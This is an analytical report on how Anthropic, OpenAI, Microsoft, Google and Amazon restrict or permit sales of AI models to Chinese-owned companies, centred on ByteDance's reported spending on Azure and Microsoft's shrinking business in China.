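Anthropic's terms already excluded customers in China, but Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explained that Chinese companies were getting around this by using subsidiaries in other countries. On September 4, 2025, Anthropic therefore barred any company controlled by owners in an unsupported region, wherever it operates. The ban includes companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. For example, if ByteDance owned an Irish holding company that owned a firm in Singapore, the ban would cover the Singapore firm as well.

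Anthropic gave several reasons. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever their employees prefer. A subsidiary abroad could use Claude to develop applications that eventually serve the Chinese military. Chinese companies could also use distillation to improve their own models and compete with American and allied technology companies.

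The first reason is a strong objection to relying on a customer's address. If Chinese officials can give orders to a parent company in Beijing, and the parent can give orders to its subsidiary, an office in Singapore offers little protection. The last reason is partly commercial, because Anthropic is one of the American companies that would face the competition. A drawback of the rule is that it excludes every Chinese-owned customer, including one that only wants to translate subtitles.

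In 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on sales to China to cover Chinese-owned companies abroad. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, but OpenAI had done so the year before. The Financial Times reported that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be among the companies affected, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

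### A ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore

ByteDance's chatbot Cici came from a subsidiary called Spring (SG). If a similar subsidiary, with its staff and bank account in Singapore, wanted to buy an American model for an app in Indonesia, OpenAI's published rules would allow it, because both countries are on its list. Anthropic's rules would prohibit the purchase, because they depend on where the owning company has its headquarters, and ByteDance's is in Beijing. ByteDance's foreign investors don't change this.

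If ByteDance sold 60% of the subsidiary to a Singaporean investor, its remaining 40% would be below Anthropic's 50% threshold. Anthropic could still refuse to sell to the subsidiary if ByteDance kept control another way, such as through special voting rights, because the 50% test is only one example of what the rule covers.

| Customer | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft, selling OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
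| ByteDance in Beijing | No | No | Yes |
| ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore | Possible, at OpenAI's discretion | No | Yes |
| A French company's office in Shanghai | No | No | Yes, if it qualifies as an enterprise customer |
| A lone developer in Beijing | No | No | No, since October 2024 |

OpenAI sells to Chinese-owned companies in Singapore, so the common statement that it refuses to sell to Chinese companies is too broad. In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they supplied AI to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. The sales were legal, although all three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms that it accuses of ties to the Chinese military. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," OpenAI said. It allows certain Chinese-owned companies to use its models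 in countries where it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse.

OpenAI's confirmation did not cover ByteDance, and OpenAI may not want ByteDance back as a direct customer. If it did, ByteDance's Singapore offices could buy from OpenAI what they now get from Azure. Some of Microsoft's sales to ByteDance may therefore be business that OpenAI could have had itself, although OpenAI's own rules bar it from serving the Beijing offices.

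The main weakness of a location rule is that it covers where a customer sends requests from, but not where the answers go afterwards. A subsidiary in Singapore could save a million answers and send them to Beijing in one file. OpenAI relies on spotting such behaviour. In June 2026 it suspended API access for users linked to Alibaba because it suspected distillation, and reported them to the US government. If the suspicion was right, the users had already collected some answers before OpenAI detected them.

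An ownership rule avoids this problem if the seller can identify the customer, which is harder than checking an internet address. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* reported that Anthropic acknowledged its ban was difficult to enforce and told Congress it believed Alibaba had created about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to use Claude. In 2026 Anthropic also introduced identity checks. The co-founder of a Beijing startup told The Information that he lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, soon after the announcement, though he did not know whether the new policy was the reason. He switched to Codex, made by OpenAI, which also prohibits customers in China but did not require identification.

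The Chinese government has its own reasons to disregard a company's Singapore address. According to NTU's *How China block of AI deal could stop 'Singapore-washing'* (2026), it had blocked a major American acquisition on national security grounds and, in April 2026, was examining "Singapore-washing", in which Chinese AI startups move abroad to distance themselves from Beijing.

The US government briefly tried restricting access to AI models by the user's nationality. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers after the government ordered it to suspend access by foreign nationals, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. The order would have allowed an American employee of ByteDance to use the models but not a French employee of an American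 company.

### Why Microsoft runs the models outside China

Microsoft has data centres near Beijing and Shanghai, but a ByteDance engineer in Beijing who uses GPT connects to one abroad, for instance in Singapore. Singapore is on OpenAI's list of supported countries, but the list applies to the customer's location. OpenAI would block the request if the engineer sent it there directly. Microsoft accepts it under its own policy on Chinese customers.

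The purpose is to protect the weights from theft. Hackers could still attack the servers in Singapore, but Chinese authorities could not order a local operator to hand over the machines.

Hosting the models abroad does not prevent distillation, because an engineer in Beijing gets the same answers wherever the server is. Some summaries of Bloomberg's report wrongly say that Microsoft hosts them abroad for this reason. To limit distillation, Microsoft would have to restrict who can buy access, how much they can buy or what they do with the answers.

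Tencent appears to have access through both Microsoft and OpenAI. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg's sources, named it as a significant buyer of AI models through Azure, and OpenAI confirmed supplying Tencent's Singapore subsidiary. If Microsoft stopped selling to Tencent in China, Tencent's staff in Singapore might still be able to use OpenAI's models, although OpenAI could decide whether to keep supplying them.

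### What Chinese law requires

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, regulate AI services that companies offer to the public. The measures require a security assessment for any service that could influence public opinion, and its provider has to register the algorithm with the authorities. They do not apply to a company that uses generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

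A ByteDance employee in Beijing can therefore use GPT to test software without the product going through this process. These rules also don't stop TikTok from using GPT for viewers in Brazil. But if ByteDance put GPT into Douyin, it would be offering the model to the Chinese public. This fits ByteDance's statement in December 2023 that it used GPT in products outside China and its own model for Doubao.

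Smaller developers had trouble working out what the rules meant for them. In November 2023 a developer whose app was available in China asked on Microsoft's help forum whether Microsoft planned to undergo a security assessment there (Spark Developer (2023), in *Azure OpenAI compliance with Chinese laws*). The developer was asking about China's earlier rules on "deep synthesis", which cover AI-generated text, images, sound and video. Those rules also require assessments for some services and impose duties on the suppliers of the underlying technology.

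These rules may be why Microsoft stopped selling to individuals. A lone developer is likely to be building something for the public, and Microsoft would find it hard to check thousands of small apps. But the press reports of Microsoft's email do not identify the "local regulatory requirements", so this is only a plausible explanation. Enterprises can also put GPT into public apps, so restricting sales to them does not solve the whole problem.

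Running a public cloud in China requires a telecommunications licence, and China has long restricted foreign companies' ability to get one, so foreign providers have worked with Chinese partners. Microsoft licenses its Azure technology to 21Vianet, a Chinese data-centre company that operates the mainland service. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Won’t Follow OpenAI in Blocking China’s Access to AI Models* loosely described Azure's Chinese business as a joint venture.

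The partnership gives OpenAI another reason to keep its weights out of China. On the mainland service, the weights would be on servers that a Chinese company runs under Chinese law. Microsoft could encrypt the files, but the chips have to be able to read the model while it runs, so the company running the servers would have a better chance of copying it than a customer who only sends requests.

### Google and Amazon

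Google sells its Gemini models to some Chinese-owned companies, including the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. It told the Financial Times that its AI services were available in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation. Google's policy is looser than OpenAI's on Hong Kong, where OpenAI does not support API access. Google also conceded that sophisticated users can get around geographical limits.

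Google sells Anthropic's models on stricter terms. The terms Anthropic (2024) published in March 2024 for Claude on Google's cloud allowed customers to use Claude only in countries Anthropic supported. Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025 also applies to customers who buy through other companies' clouds, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. A ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore could therefore meet Google's location requirement for Gemini but still be ineligible for Claude on the same cloud.

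Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells models through Bedrock, its counterpart to Microsoft Foundry. By August 2026 these included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026). AWS makes Bedrock's models available by default in its ordinary commercial regions, and customers accept the developer's licence terms when they first use a model, as AWS's *Request access to models* explains.

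For Claude, most new customers also have to fill in a form with their company's name, website and industry, the intended users and what they plan to do with the model. The form has no field for the company's owners, and Amazon grants access as soon as the customer submits it. Anthropic or Amazon could use the company name to check ownership later, but the form alone would not stop a Chinese-owned subsidiary with an unfamiliar name.

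A thread on Amazon's support forum, *Bedrock Claude Model Access Request Failure*, suggests that location can affect access to Claude. One user got access to models from Amazon and Meta, but was told when requesting Claude that the offer was unavailable in that country or not intended for that account. Another user guessed that the account was Chinese. Nobody confirmed the guess, so this is weak evidence about Amazon's policy, but it fits with Amazon applying Anthropic's restrictions to Claude and not to the other models.

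Amazon's instructions for Bedrock leave unclear whether Chinese-owned companies can buy Amazon's own models or OpenAI's. OpenAI agreed to sell through Amazon long after it had blocked API traffic from China, so it could have asked for the same limits on Bedrock. If it did, ByteDance could not replace Azure with Bedrock for its staff in Beijing.

The Next Web reported that Microsoft sells Chinese customers models from OpenAI and other companies, but not from Anthropic. ByteDance can therefore use its Microsoft account in Beijing to buy GPT but not Claude.

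## The June 2026 report and what its figures mean

The claim that ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer comes from the article Ford and Hawkins published on June 17, 2026. They relied on unnamed people for ByteDance's rank and spending, but had firmer evidence for some other figures.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| ByteDance has generally been Microsoft's biggest AI customer in recent years, largely using OpenAI models | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
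| ByteDance is on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services | Some of those people |
| Ant Group, Meituan and Tencent also spend significant sums on AI models through Azure | Unnamed people familiar with the business |
| Azure's AI revenue was growing faster in China than in any other sales territory | Transcript of an internal Microsoft sales meeting in July 2025 |
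| China accounted for about 1.5% of Microsoft's revenue in 2024 | Testimony to Congress by Brad Smith, Microsoft's president |

Ford and Hawkins did not say how many sources they had or mention any document showing ByteDance's spending. Only some of the people who described ByteDance's rank also gave the $1 billion figure, so the rank has slightly broader support than the figure.

None of the companies confirmed or denied the figures. Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment, and ByteDance, Meituan and Tencent did not respond. An Ant Group spokesperson said that the company develops its own AI models and that its core products don't rely on external ones.

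The Information's reporting supports Bloomberg's account of ByteDance as a very large buyer, although the two news organisations may have shared some sources. In 2024 The Information reported that TikTok accounted for nearly a quarter of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models. In November 2026 it described ByteDance's contract with Microsoft as already large and reported talks on roughly $500 million more. Only Bloomberg's sources support the figure of $1 billion a year.

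### Common misreadings

The Next Web shortened the claim in its headline to "ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer", though its first sentence kept Bloomberg's words "generally" and "in recent years". Readers could take the headline to mean that ByteDance had just moved into first place. Bloomberg's sources said ByteDance had held that position for most of several years, and the word "generally" allows that another customer was ahead at times, perhaps even in June 2026.

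Bloomberg's claim covers Microsoft's AI customers worldwide. Other outlets changed it to Microsoft's biggest customer in China, which is much less surprising because ByteDance is one of the largest companies there. An August 2026 article on ifeng called ByteDance one of Microsoft's biggest AI customers of recent years, which is more cautious than Bloomberg's claim and easier to defend.

The $1 billion is a projection. "On track to spend" suggests that ByteDance would reach that amount if it kept buying at its current or expected pace, and Bloomberg did not name the year. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that ByteDance's annual spending already exceeded $1 billion, and converted this to HK$78 billion, ten times the correct amount. A June headline on ifeng also said that ByteDance spends $1 billion every year, although the article correctly described the sum as expected.

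The $1 billion that Bloomberg reported ByteDance would spend covers other AI and cloud services as well as OpenAI's models.

### What "AI customer" has to leave out

OpenAI pays Microsoft far more than ByteDance does. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in fiscal 2026, which ended in June. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft earned another $10 billion from OpenAI in the next three months, about 11% of its total revenue for the quarter. These figures include the share of its own sales that OpenAI pays Microsoft, so not all of the money is for computing.

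OpenAI has committed to spending even more in the future. In October 2025 it agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, a figure that 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) still gave a year later. OpenAI has presumably used some of it since, but Microsoft's accounts show that most of it must remain.

Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that customers had signed contracts for $678 billion that it had not yet counted as revenue. This was 84% more than a year earlier, so the earlier total was about $368 billion. Excluding OpenAI, the growth was 25%. Even if none of the earlier total was OpenAI's, that growth would bring the other customers to about $461 billion, which leaves at least $217 billion for OpenAI. At the end of September, the total was $677 billion, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*.

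Anthropic committed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure. Even spread over ten years, that would be $3 billion a year, three times ByteDance's projected spending. But Anthropic may have used little of it so far. Microsoft told investors that nearly 90% of its $214 billion of cloud revenue in fiscal 2026 came from customers other than "frontier model companies", its term for developers of the most advanced models. If all of OpenAI's $24.1 billion counts as cloud revenue, OpenAI alone accounts for 11% of the total, which leaves little for Anthropic. ByteDance could therefore have spent more than Anthropic that year, though it could not have spent more than OpenAI.

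Bloomberg's claim therefore holds only if "AI customer" excludes OpenAI. Microsoft doesn't always exclude it. In July, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, named OpenAI among the customers that use Microsoft's own processors. Bloomberg's sources probably meant companies that buy finished AI models and services from Microsoft, not developers that rent its computers to train and run their own models. This reading fits the description of ByteDance as largely using OpenAI's models.

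ByteDance also develops its own AI models, so this reading depends on what a company buys rather than what kind of company it is. If ByteDance rents chips from Azure to train or run them, that spending is the same kind of purchase as OpenAI's and should not count towards ByteDance's rank.

With OpenAI excluded, ByteDance's first place is plausible. Microsoft had 100,000 customers on Foundry in July 2026. It reported that the number using tokens at a rate of a trillion a year had quadrupled, which suggests it considers that rate very heavy use. At November list prices, a trillion GPT-6.2 Astra tokens cost $8 million as input or $40 million as output. At those prices, a customer would have to use at least 25 trillion tokens a year to spend $1 billion.

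Large buyers of Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, also spend far less than ByteDance. The biggest Copilot deployment that Microsoft named in July was at NHS England, which is rolling it out to 505,000 clinicians and other staff. At $30 per person per month, Copilot's launch price for businesses in 2023, this would cost about $180 million a year before any discount. To match ByteDance's spending, the NHS would have to pay about $165 per person per month.

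These comparisons make Bloomberg's claim more believable but cannot confirm it, because Microsoft does not publish what most customers spend. It reports OpenAI's payments because accounting rules require companies to disclose business with related parties, and Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI. ByteDance is not a related party. According to Microsoft's annual report, no single customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in fiscal 2026, but that threshold was $33 billion.

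### How large $1 billion is

The projected spending is large for a single customer but small for Microsoft.

| Compared with | Amount | $1 billion as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models, annual rate in March 2024 | $1 billion | 100% |
| Microsoft's AI revenue, annual rate in April 2026 | $37 billion | 2.7% |
| Azure's revenue, fiscal 2026 | More than $100 billion | Just under 1% |
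| Microsoft's total revenue, fiscal 2026 | $331.8 billion | 0.3% |

In March 2024 TikTok was paying Microsoft at an annual rate of about $240 million. An increase to $1 billion in June 2026 would be slightly more than fourfold, and would mean that ByteDance alone was about to spend as much as all Azure customers together had been spending on OpenAI's models two years earlier.

But the $240 million was for OpenAI's models alone. If only half of the $1 billion is for those models, ByteDance's spending on them has roughly doubled since 2024. If TikTok's figure left out purchases by other parts of ByteDance, the real increase is even smaller.

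Even a fourfold increase, spread evenly over the 27 months, comes to nearly 90% a year, while Microsoft (2026) announced in April that its AI business had passed an annual rate of $37 billion, up 123% in a year. So ByteDance's share of Microsoft's AI sales was probably shrinking, even as its bill rose.

The $37 billion seems to include OpenAI's own payments, so ByteDance's share of it understates its share among ordinary customers. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported an analysis of Microsoft's filings that traced around 70% of its AI revenue to OpenAI. If that is right, everyone else was paying about $11 billion a year, and ByteDance's $1 billion would be 9% of that. The 9% is an upper estimate, because some of ByteDance's spending may be on services that Microsoft does not count as AI.

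Azure has also kept growing since Bloomberg's report. Its revenue rose 48% to $33.17 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). ByteDance would account for $250 million of that revenue, or about 0.75%.

Microsoft might not lose the full $1 billion if ByteDance left. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told investors in July that demand for Azure still exceeded available capacity. Microsoft could probably rent other customers some of the computers that ByteDance had been using, depending on which data centres they are in and what those customers need.

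### China's 1.5% of revenue

Smith's figure of 1.5% is the best evidence of how small Microsoft's Chinese business is. Microsoft's revenue in fiscal 2024 was $245.1 billion, so 1.5% would be about $3.7 billion, or slightly more if Smith's figure refers to calendar 2024.

ByteDance's $1 billion would be 27% of that $3.7 billion, but the two amounts are about two years apart and Microsoft grew a lot in between, so 27% isn't a reliable estimate of ByteDance's share of Microsoft's revenue in China. If China still accounted for 1.5% of Microsoft's revenue in fiscal 2026, revenue from China would be about $5 billion, and ByteDance's share would be a fifth.

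A bigger problem is that Microsoft may not record ByteDance's payments as Chinese revenue. If a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore signs the contract and pays the bill, and the models run in a data centre there, Microsoft could reasonably record the sale in Singapore, even though the parent company is in Beijing and some users may be too. Ford and Hawkins reported that Microsoft teams based in Asia manage ByteDance's account, but did not report which subsidiary pays or where Microsoft records the revenue.

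Microsoft's annual report does not settle this, because it divides revenue only between the United States ($170.8 billion in fiscal 2026) and all other countries ($161 billion). The split is partly approximate, because Microsoft cannot practically trace some billings of multinational organisations to a country.

If Microsoft records ByteDance's spending outside China, the 1.5% figure understates how much of its revenue depends on Chinese companies. A ban on selling AI to Chinese-owned customers could then cost Microsoft revenue that it doesn't count as Chinese sales. But a loss of $1 billion would be only about 0.3% of its total revenue.

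### Althoff's growth figures

Judson Althoff, then Microsoft's chief commercial officer, told employees at the July 2025 meeting that Azure's AI revenue was growing faster in China than anywhere else. It had risen 400% in fiscal 2024 and about tripled in fiscal 2025. He said the United States and China were home to the world's best AI and called Microsoft "the one company bringing those two places together."

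The transcript is good evidence of what Althoff told the sales staff. He was well placed to know the figures, but he was also trying to motivate his audience. Microsoft has not published the revenue behind the figures.

An increase of 400% makes revenue five times as large. If it then tripled, Azure's AI revenue in China was fifteen times as high in fiscal 2025 as in fiscal 2023. People sometimes use "400%" loosely to mean four times as much, which would make the total increase twelvefold. The two Chinese articles on ifeng translated the tripling differently. One correctly described it as growth of about two times the original amount, while the other described it as growth of nearly three times, which literally means close to a quadrupling.

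The missing starting figure matters much more than whether the increase was twelvefold or fifteenfold. The table applies both multiples to three invented amounts for fiscal 2023.

| Azure's AI revenue in China, fiscal 2023 (invented) | Fiscal 2025 after twelvefold growth | Fiscal 2025 after fifteenfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $120 million | $150 million |
| $50 million | $600 million | $750 million |
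| $100 million | $1.2 billion | $1.5 billion |

Althoff's percentages fit all three rows. China would be a minor market for Azure's AI in the top row and a major one in the bottom row. The fastest-growing territory also doesn't necessarily add the most revenue. A territory that grows fivefold from $10 million adds $40 million, while one that doubles from $1 billion adds $1 billion.

The starting figure was probably low. Microsoft began offering OpenAI's models to businesses in Hong Kong in March 2023, four months before fiscal 2024 began. If it started selling them on the mainland at about the same time, fiscal 2023 included only a few months of sales, and even modest demand would have produced a large percentage increase the next year.

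TikTok's payments allow a rough estimate of the AI revenue in Microsoft's China sales territory. Suppose Microsoft counted TikTok in that territory, and the territory's AI revenue in fiscal 2024 was $240 million, equal to TikTok's annual rate in March 2024. Revenue would then have been $48 million to $60 million in fiscal 2023 and, after tripling, $720 million in fiscal 2025. This is compatible with ByteDance being on track for $1 billion a year by mid-2026. But the estimate shows only that the reports can be consistent, because TikTok may have paid less in other months, other Chinese companies were buying too, and Microsoft may have counted TikTok in a different territory.

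### Ant Group, Meituan and Tencent

Ford and Hawkins named three other large Chinese buyers: Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay; Meituan, best known for food delivery; and Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and a large games business. Like ByteDance, all three train their own AI models.

Bloomberg's sources called the three companies significant spenders on AI models but gave no amounts or ranking. If ByteDance has generally been Microsoft's biggest AI customer, each of the three has probably spent less than ByteDance in most of the last few years, though their combined spending could still be higher.

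Ant Group's reply does not contradict the report. The reply covered only "core products", so Ant could develop its own models and still buy others for different uses, such as helping its programmers or running a minor product abroad. Ant also did not deny being an Azure customer.

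## What ByteDance buys the models for, and why Microsoft stayed in China

ByteDance probably uses OpenAI's models mostly in its businesses outside China and to help its programmers write software. Neither ByteDance nor Microsoft has published a breakdown of ByteDance's use, and the recent evidence for both purposes comes from unnamed people. Microsoft considered leaving China in 2023 but stayed, partly because supporting companies like ByteDance abroad was profitable, according to The Standard's *Microsoft retreats in China*, a reprint of an August 2026 Reuters report.

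### What ByteDance does with the models

Ford and Hawkins wrote in June 2026 that it was unclear how ByteDance, Meituan and Tencent use the models they buy on Azure. They cited people familiar with the three businesses who said much of the spending supports expansion outside China. That claim covers the three companies combined, so ByteDance's own share could differ, and "much" may not mean most.

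In November, Yicai's *字节跳动拟追加5亿美元微软云服务合同* (2026) reported that Microsoft believes ByteDance mainly uses OpenAI's models for tasks including software development. The short article, from a Chinese business news outlet, attributed its information only to market sources. Microsoft has some basis for a view, since it can see how many tokens a customer uses and runs automated monitoring. But Yicai did not explain how Microsoft reached this view, and Microsoft has an interest in believing it because software development is much less controversial than training a competing model.

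The evidence for particular uses varies a lot in quality, and the best of it is old.

| Use | Evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots outside China (Cici and Coze) | ByteDance's own statement, press reports and the models that Coze offered its users | 2023 and 2024 |
| Search results on TikTok | Press report of a test | May 2024 |
| Testing ByteDance's own models | ByteDance's own statement | December 2023 |
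| Expansion outside China in general | Unnamed people, speaking of three companies | June 2026 |
| Software development | Microsoft's belief, reported second-hand | November 2026 |
| Moderation, advertising and customer service abroad | Inference by a Chinese commentator | August 2026 |

The June and November reports can both be true. An engineer in Beijing who used GPT to write code for TikTok's shopping service in Brazil would be both developing software and supporting expansion abroad. Microsoft also markets the models in China for software development, as well as for other uses such as automating customer service, so ByteDance would be using them much as Microsoft suggests.

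ByteDance's programming tool Trae could also account for some of this use. When ByteDance launched Trae outside China in January 2025, users could choose between OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025 would bar ByteDance from offering Claude in Trae, which makes OpenAI's models more important to the product. But the app's list of models does not show which company supplied them or how much people use each one.

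Programming could easily produce a bill of the reported size. Suppose ByteDance gave 50,000 programmers access to GPT-6.2 Astra, and each used 2.5 million input tokens and 500,000 output tokens per working day. That much usage is plausible for someone who runs coding agents, which read many files and try several solutions before they finish. At list prices, each programmer's usage would cost $40 a day, or $10,000 over 250 working days, and the total would be $500 million a year.

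Simple work on a huge scale can cost much less. Suppose TikTok used the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol to check 100 million comments a day for abuse, with 500 input tokens and 10 output tokens per comment. That would cost about $110,000 a day, or $40 million a year. The quantities in both examples are invented, but they show why the number of people who see a GPT feature is a poor guide to what ByteDance pays for it.

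### Why ByteDance does not just use Doubao

The simplest reason for a company with its own models to buy others is that the others are better at some tasks. ByteDance's managers conceded in August 2026 that foreign competitors had pulled ahead in large models. For programming, a slightly better model can be worth a much higher price. If a programmer costs $400 for an eight-hour day and GPT costs $40 a day, GPT is worth buying over a free alternative once it saves the programmer 48 minutes a day more than the alternative would.

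ByteDance may also have accepted that its own models will improve more slowly than they could. *ByteDance founder shuns AI distillation, wary of more US scrutiny* (Hess, 2026) reports that the founder, Zhang Yiming, said the company would not use distillation even if its models fell behind those of Chinese competitors. If ByteDance follows this policy, it has more reason to pay for OpenAI's models where its own are not yet good enough.

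GPT's language skills may be another reason to buy it. An August 2026 commentary on ifeng argued that GPT still had an advantage in moderating content, placing advertisements and answering customers abroad, because these jobs require a good grasp of many languages and cultures. It also pointed out that Azure's customers get OpenAI's newest models quickly. The commentary offered no test results, and no evidence that ByteDance uses GPT for these jobs. But the argument makes sense for TikTok, which handles slang and insults in far more languages than Douyin does.

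API access also includes the use of Microsoft's chips. To run Doubao for users in Europe or Latin America, ByteDance has to find enough processors in the right places itself, and US rules have made it harder for Chinese companies to buy or rent the best ones. GPT could therefore be attractive even for tasks that Doubao does equally well, although nobody has reported that ByteDance buys it for this reason.

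ByteDance cannot use some of its strong models everywhere. In early 2026 it released its Seedance 2.0 video model in China but put the global launch on hold, The Information reported. GPT would not have replaced a video model, but the delay shows that a product ByteDance sells at home may not be ready for customers abroad.

Buying from a competitor is common in this business, and Ant Group, Meituan and Tencent also do it. Even Microsoft, which has rights to all of OpenAI's models, has reportedly considered using DeepSeek's in Copilot to save money, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft China is now 1.5% of revenue, and 15 offices gone* (2026).

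### How much ByteDance depends on Azure

ByteDance spends much more on its own AI than it pays Microsoft, and it could afford to pay Microsoft far more. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance had a preliminary plan for about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) of capital spending in 2026, which covers long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. If ByteDance has raised that budget since, its Azure bill is even smaller by comparison.

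| ByteDance's figure | Amount | Reported $1 billion for Microsoft as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Profit, first half of 2026, doubled to give a full year | $40 billion | 2.5% |
| Capital spending planned for 2026 | $23 billion | 4% |
| AI revenue, annual rate | $4 billion | 25% |

The 4% makes the Azure bill look a little too small, because ByteDance can use a chip for several years, while a payment for tokens covers only those requests. If the equipment in the 2026 plan lasts five years, it costs $4.6 billion a year, and $1 billion is 22% of that. But ByteDance is also still using equipment from earlier years, so the real share is between 4% and 22%. The 25% is also an imperfect comparison, because the Azure bill supports TikTok and other businesses whose income does not count as AI revenue.

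In China, ByteDance is trying to depend less on American hardware. In June 2026 it was speeding up its move to Chinese chips and considering orders from smaller makers, including Biren, MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX, Moore Threads and Enflame, according to The Next Web, which cited the South China Morning Post. Using several suppliers protects ByteDance if one cannot deliver enough chips, but engineers have to adapt the software that runs Doubao to each maker's chips.

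Those chips cannot directly replace what ByteDance buys from Microsoft. ByteDance can run Doubao on a Moore Threads chip, but not GPT-6.2 Astra, because it does not have the weights. Chinese chips would reduce its need for Azure only if its own models became good enough to take over GPT's work and it had the capacity to run them where it needs them. ByteDance seems to want this, as it keeps developing its own models and reportedly plans its own AI agent, ChinaTechNews wrote.

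If Microsoft stopped selling to ByteDance tomorrow, Doubao and Douyin would probably be little affected. Products abroad that send requests to GPT would need another model, and ByteDance could choose among its own, Google's and the many open-weight ones. Sending the same requests to a different address is fairly easy, but engineers would have to rewrite instructions and test the results in every language. Programmers in Beijing might lose more, since they cannot legitimately get OpenAI's best models directly from OpenAI, and Anthropic does not sell to them.

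Moving off Azure's other services would take longer. If TikTok stores user records in Azure's databases, it would have to copy them elsewhere without losing any or interrupting the app. Nobody has reported how much of ByteDance's data is on Azure, so it is hard to judge how dependent it is on these services. On the evidence available, losing OpenAI's models would make ByteDance's products worse and its programmers slower for a while, but it would not threaten the company.

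### Why companies like Shein want a Western cloud

Two Microsoft sources told Reuters that ByteDance and Shein, a fashion retailer with Chinese roots that sells mainly abroad, use Azure to manage data in line with foreign regulations. Both companies have important businesses serving Western customers, whose data is subject to legal conditions.

The European Union's data protection law, for example, lets a company send personal data outside the EU only if the data remains protected to a comparable standard. If a customer in Lyon orders a dress from Shein, the law covers her name, address and payment details, which Shein can keep in an Azure data centre inside the EU. If she complains about the order, a model in the EU can write the reply, so her complaint does not have to go to a server in China.

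Data stored in Europe still needs protection when people elsewhere can open it. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, largely because TikTok had not shown that European users' data was properly protected when its staff in China viewed it remotely. Azure can provide the data centre and tools to limit and record access to the data, but ByteDance has to decide which employees get access.

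The ifeng commentary gave two other reasons to choose Azure. Microsoft has data centres in more than 60 regions, while a company that built its own would need at least two or three years for permits, construction and testing. Azure also holds many security and privacy certificates. These cover Microsoft's facilities and procedures, so Shein would have less to prove to a regulator, but it would still have to handle its customers' data lawfully in its own software. The commentary therefore overstated the benefit when it claimed that Azure's customers could simply inherit the certificates.

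A Chinese cloud company with data centres in Europe could meet many of the same requirements, but it has to answer to the Chinese government, which worries some foreign regulators and business customers. Choosing Microsoft removes this worry about the cloud company but not about ByteDance, whose headquarters are still in Beijing.

Data rules explain why ByteDance needs servers abroad, but not why it buys GPT. It could rent chips in Frankfurt, install its own model and keep the data just as close to users. It must therefore be buying OpenAI's models for their quality, because chips are scarce, or for convenience. The same distinction applies to Shein, which Reuters' sources said uses Azure for data, without saying whether it buys OpenAI's models.

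### Microsoft's retreat

At least 15 of Microsoft's branch offices and joint ventures in China closed in the five years to August 2026. Reuters found the closures in corporate filings, so they are the best-supported part of its report. Five company sources described Microsoft's strategy as one of retreat.

Microsoft had once been sure it should stay in China. When Google was about to leave the country in 2010 over censorship and cyberattacks, Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, suggested that Google was overreacting. Microsoft complied with censorship rules that Google would not accept, and invested in startup incubators with the Chinese government.

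But the government was a difficult customer. Chinese officials grew suspicious of Western technology after revelations that American companies had helped Washington spy on other governments. Microsoft responded with a government edition of Windows 10. Satya Nadella personally negotiated its release with finance ministry officials, according to one of Reuters' sources. Some agencies adopted it, but it did not sell as well as Microsoft had hoped, said Alain Crozier, who ran Microsoft's business in China until 2021.

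In 2017 China also introduced purchasing guidelines that favoured "safe and reliable" products, and Microsoft said the government had never accepted a foreign operating system as compliant. Officials could still buy Windows, but to do so they had to run more security checks and get extra approval, according to Paul Triolo, a technology policy expert at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group. Reuters checked six government purchasing guides published between December 2023 and May 2026. Five did not recommend Microsoft, and the sixth listed the special edition of Windows with additional requirements.

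American export controls also made it harder for Microsoft to expand its AI and cloud business in China. In 2023 some executives argued that the company was taking too much geopolitical risk for too little money, and Microsoft considered leaving. Only one of Reuters' sources described this argument, and that person stressed that Microsoft had no current plans to leave. Microsoft put China's share of its revenue at about 1.5% in 2024, which helps explain why some executives wanted to leave.

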